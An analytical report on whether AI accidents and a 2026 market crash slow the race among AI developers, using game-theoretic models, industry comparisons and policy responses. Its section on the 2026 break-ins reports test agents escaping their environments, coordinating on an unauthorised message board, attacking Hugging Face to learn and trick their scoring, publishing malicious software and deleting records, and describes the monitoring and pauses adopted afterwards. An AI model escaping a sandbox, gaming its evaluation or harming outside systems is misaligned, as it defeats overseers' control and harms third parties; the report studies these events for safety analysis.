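| Were investors hoping to resell? | Trading volumes, loans to investors, and prices when insiders become free to sell | Prices drop when insiders can sell, although forecasts haven't changed |

Analysts' profit forecasts would help with all of these if they covered AI developers and data centre owners separately and excluded sales that suppliers had financed. The forecasts would also need to be dated precisely enough to show whether they fell before or after share prices did.

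Nvidia expects to file its delayed report by about 9 December, the day the Federal Reserve finishes its meeting. If the accounts prove accurate and Nvidia's shares recover while Oracle's and CoreWeave's don't, the scandal probably caused much of Nvidia's fall, and doubts about borrowing and spending probably caused the falls in the other two. The big cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 will be better evidence. If the companies cut spending while their data centres are full, investors or lenders may have lost patience, but a cut after rents had fallen would suggest that the companies had built more than their customers needed.

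## Whether accidents and market crashes make developers more careful

A developer might slow down because its agents have caused an accident, which changes what people believe about the danger. It might also slow down because investors have stopped funding it after a market crash, leaving it with less to spend and less to win.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, will have no decisive effect on the race by itself, although many people expect it to slow the race. Such a disaster raises everyone's estimate of the harm another would do, but in Tan's model that harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

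An accident could also make developers less sure that their own systems are safe. Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs $10 billion, and a disaster would cost each developer $100 billion. If an accident lowers both developers' estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 50%, they wait a little longer, deploying when the AI is worth $20 billion instead of $12.5 billion. But the value at which deployment is worth the risk rises from $37.5 billion to $120 billion, so the range in which they deploy at an expected loss becomes four times as wide.

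A rival's accident can make a player deploy sooner. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%, it deploys once its AI is worth $6.25 billion. If an accident lowers its estimate for the rival to 72%, that threshold drops to $2.5 billion. Tan therefore thinks an accident will help only if it leads to new rules that make the leader pay for unsafe deployment or share the prize.

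### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get past (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

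*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database at Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during security tests. The earliest incident happened in January. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had left them connected by mistake. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that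 their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These accidents were much milder than the warning shots Tan has in mind, such as a financial market crash or a power cut at hospitals. They also followed even milder warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't understand what that meant.

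OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Tan's model can't explain this failure well, because its players know the danger and weigh it against the prize. An accident can make a developer more careful by exposing gaps like this in its precautions, even if the reward for speed stays the same.

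### How the developers responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

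OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the accident. In early August it delayed the release of a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman wrote that the pause would affect later releases but that he still expected "to ship great new models soon."

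Anthropic paused some security tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. It made its biggest known staff shift before the July disclosures. In the spring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Anthropic had seen that its models were becoming attractive to thieves and that it was using far more agents internally. It didn't need a public accident to act, because its own assets were at risk.

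In February Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles, but added that neither company was stopping.

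By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. These releases might have come earlier without the pauses, but the accidents didn't end the contest for first place. Tan's forecast has therefore held up so far, although developers did pause some kinds of work for weeks.

The models themselves may have become somewhat safer. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world.

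### Which responses changed the reward for speed

In Tan's terms, a response slows the race if it makes leading less attractive compared with following. By early December few of the responses did this:

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and monitoring | Adopted by OpenAI alone | Slows OpenAI but gives rivals no reason to wait |
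| White House Accord | Signed, but voluntary | None |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements announced | None directly, but they could show whether a firm is keeping a promise to go slower |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November | Makes accidents more expensive if the state wins |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Would require approval before an advanced model's release |
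| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Would make developers liable for harm to outsiders and allow limits on speed |

California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit comes closest to the private liability that Tan recommends. But Tan would make developers put up the money before deployment, whereas a court decides years later, and a firm in a hurry may give little weight to a distant and uncertain penalty.

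The penalty would also have to be large. Suppose skipping a month of safety work gives a developer a lead worth $500 million but raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. The developer will do the work only if an accident would cost it more than $5 billion. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause must have cost much more, since OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays", but the company gives no total.

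Outside evaluators could make penalties easier to apply by finding out what went wrong. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees have. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Both companies can remove confidential material from the published reports. METR wants a full investigation to let researchers run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

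The bills would change the reward for speed the most, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the break-ins help lead Congress to pass a strong version, they will have slowed the race, as Tan thinks a warning shot can.

Trout expects fierce competition to make developers invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often part of a good product, but thinks they neglect catastrophic risks. The response to the break-ins fits this view, as developers quickly fixed the kind of failure that had embarrassed them and exposed their own systems. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the break-ins.

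### When money runs short

A market crash seems like a simpler way to slow AI down. A developer that can't raise money can't buy as many chips, so it trains its next model later and safety researchers have more time.

But a developer close to bankruptcy may take more risk. Suppose it owes its lenders $3 billion. If it tests its new agent carefully, the company will be worth $2 billion, all of which will go to the lenders. If it releases the agent at once, the company has a 20% chance of being worth $6 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The early release lowers the company's expected value from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. But the owners' expected payoff rises from zero to $600 million, because they have a 20% chance of keeping the $3 billion left after repaying the debt. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $2 billion to $600 million.

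Many American savings banks made this kind of gamble in the 1980s. They were already insolvent, but regulators let them stay open, and savers had little reason to withdraw their money because their deposits were insured. Taxpayers paid more than $120 billion. AI developers could take similar gambles if they expected the government to rescue them. Odlyzko warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a financial rescue after an AI crash would again leave wealthy risk-takers with the gains and everyone else with the losses.

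The effect of a crash on developers also depends on its cause. If lenders become more cautious, developers have less to spend, but the prize stays the same. If investors conclude that AI will earn less than they thought, the prize shrinks as well. If deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, nobody in Tan's model wants to lead once the AI is worth less than $12.5 billion. A developer that lowers its estimate of the AI's value from $30 billion to $10 billion would therefore stop racing, even though the danger hasn't changed.

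### The critical market size

A shortage of money can make even a solvent developer less careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer depends on the size of the market. Below a critical size, firms can expect to gain from AGI, and more money makes it safer. Above that size, they expect to lose but race anyway, and more money makes it more dangerous. UChicago Harris describes this as a reason to combine support for developers with limits on their number. By reducing firms' resources, a crash would make AGI more dangerous in a small market and safer in a crowded one.

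A simplified version of the model shows why. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, assume that the risk of doom depends on how the firm that reaches AGI first has divided its spending between speed and safety. Suppose the risk equals the share of its budget that this firm spends on speed. Building AGI safely earns the winner $100 billion, doom costs every firm $50 billion, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If the whole industry spent its entire budget on speed, AGI would take six months on average. The critical size is then four firms, and a crash that cuts all budgets by 75% has these effects:

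| | Risk of doom before the crash | Risk after | Average wait for AGI before | Wait after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 27% | 29% | 1.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Ten firms | 37% | 36% | 1.4 years | 5.6 years |

With only two firms, one that takes its time still has a good chance of a valuable win later. The crash delays that win, which makes patience less rewarding. With ten firms, one that takes its time mostly expects a rival to finish first, perhaps with disastrous results. The crash delays that outcome, so the firm has less reason to hurry.

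Both changes in risk are small compared with the extra years of waiting, during which safety researchers could learn things that the example leaves out. The number of surviving firms also matters more than their budgets. If the crash drove out eight of the ten firms and the other two shared what was left of the industry's budget, the risk would fall from 37% to 29%. Nobody knows whether the real AI industry is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how large the prize and the danger are.

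### Airlines, factories and oil wells

Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that financial trouble makes firms less safe. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose published a study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. In 2016 Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at American workplaces rose when companies had more debt or their cash flow fell.

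These findings fit the idea that firms short of money save on maintenance, training and supervision. An AI developer could likewise cut its monitoring, which by OpenAI's estimate would free a good deal of computing power for other work. By analogy with the small airlines, the danger would be greatest at start-ups, whereas Google can pay for monitoring out of its advertising income even if AI shares collapse.

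The idea that failing firms gamble has less support. Erik Gilje, also in 2016, found that oil and gas companies took less risk with their drilling as they approached financial distress, particularly if they had borrowed from banks or had to renew their loans soon. Lenders who can refuse to renew a loan have some control over the borrower, and may use it to stop a developer from risking the company on a new agent. But they have little reason to care about harm to outsiders unless the company would have to pay for it.

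Airlines also don't become much more dangerous as they grow richer, whereas an AI developer may use extra money to train a more powerful model. A market crash could therefore make developers more careless with their existing models while delaying the models that would do the most damage. The studies of airlines and workplaces are evidence only for the increase in carelessness.

### Shareholders and safety staff

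Anthropic went public during the market fall, and in August OpenAI was preparing for an expected listing. A listed company has to publish audited accounts and tell investors about major risks, and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This makes a serious accident harder to hide and more expensive for the company.

But listed companies also face pressure to meet quarterly profit forecasts. In 2017 Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that workers suffered more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. Managers may have pushed workers harder or spent less on safety to meet the forecast. A developer under the same pressure could shorten a test to release a product before the quarter ends.

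A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, can also raise expectations. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* points out that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told investors about a possible market of $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it for business applications. The whole world spends only $5–6 trillion on IT and software. The essay argues that the first firm to reach AGI won't receive a great windfall. Developers who agreed would have less reason to race, but a company that has described such a market to investors will find it hard to admit that the windfall doesn't exist.

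Employees can push developers to be more careful. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left by August, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Losing its best people by rushing hurts a developer but not its rivals, and in Tan's model that kind of harm can slow the race. This pressure may weaken in a crash, because researchers have fewer other jobs to go to.

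The 2026 crash has so far shown little about whether market crashes make developers more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November while AI shares were falling, but they had probably paid for most of the training before the fall began. Their budgets and staffing for 2027 will be a better test.

### Whether a bust would help AI safety

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay about language models (LLMs), predicts that a bust would help AI safety in two ways and hurt it in several others. The essay assumes that if the industry is in a bubble, current models aren't close to AGI, so the main benefit would be more time. Researchers might also be able to use language models in alignment work. But people would dismiss warnings about AGI as marketing, funders and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would choose other careers.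 The essay recommends preparing for this by pointing to harm that AI already does and working more closely with people who study everyday problems such as manipulative recommendation systems.

It is doubtful that a market crash would provide extra time, because a bubble doesn't show that the technology is weak. According to the essay itself, AI could transform the economy while its developers fail to earn back their investment. METR found in November 2026, while the market was falling, that AI's abilities were still improving rapidly. Investors may misjudge who will profit from powerful agents but still be right about how soon those agents will arrive.

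According to one reply to the essay, a bust might leave the largest models of 2031 with only about a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. A surviving company such as Google could hire researchers from its failed rivals and buy their nearly finished data centres. If computing power for the largest models would otherwise have doubled every year, a third as much would put developers about 19 months behind. Safety researchers could use that extra time only if someone still paid for their work.
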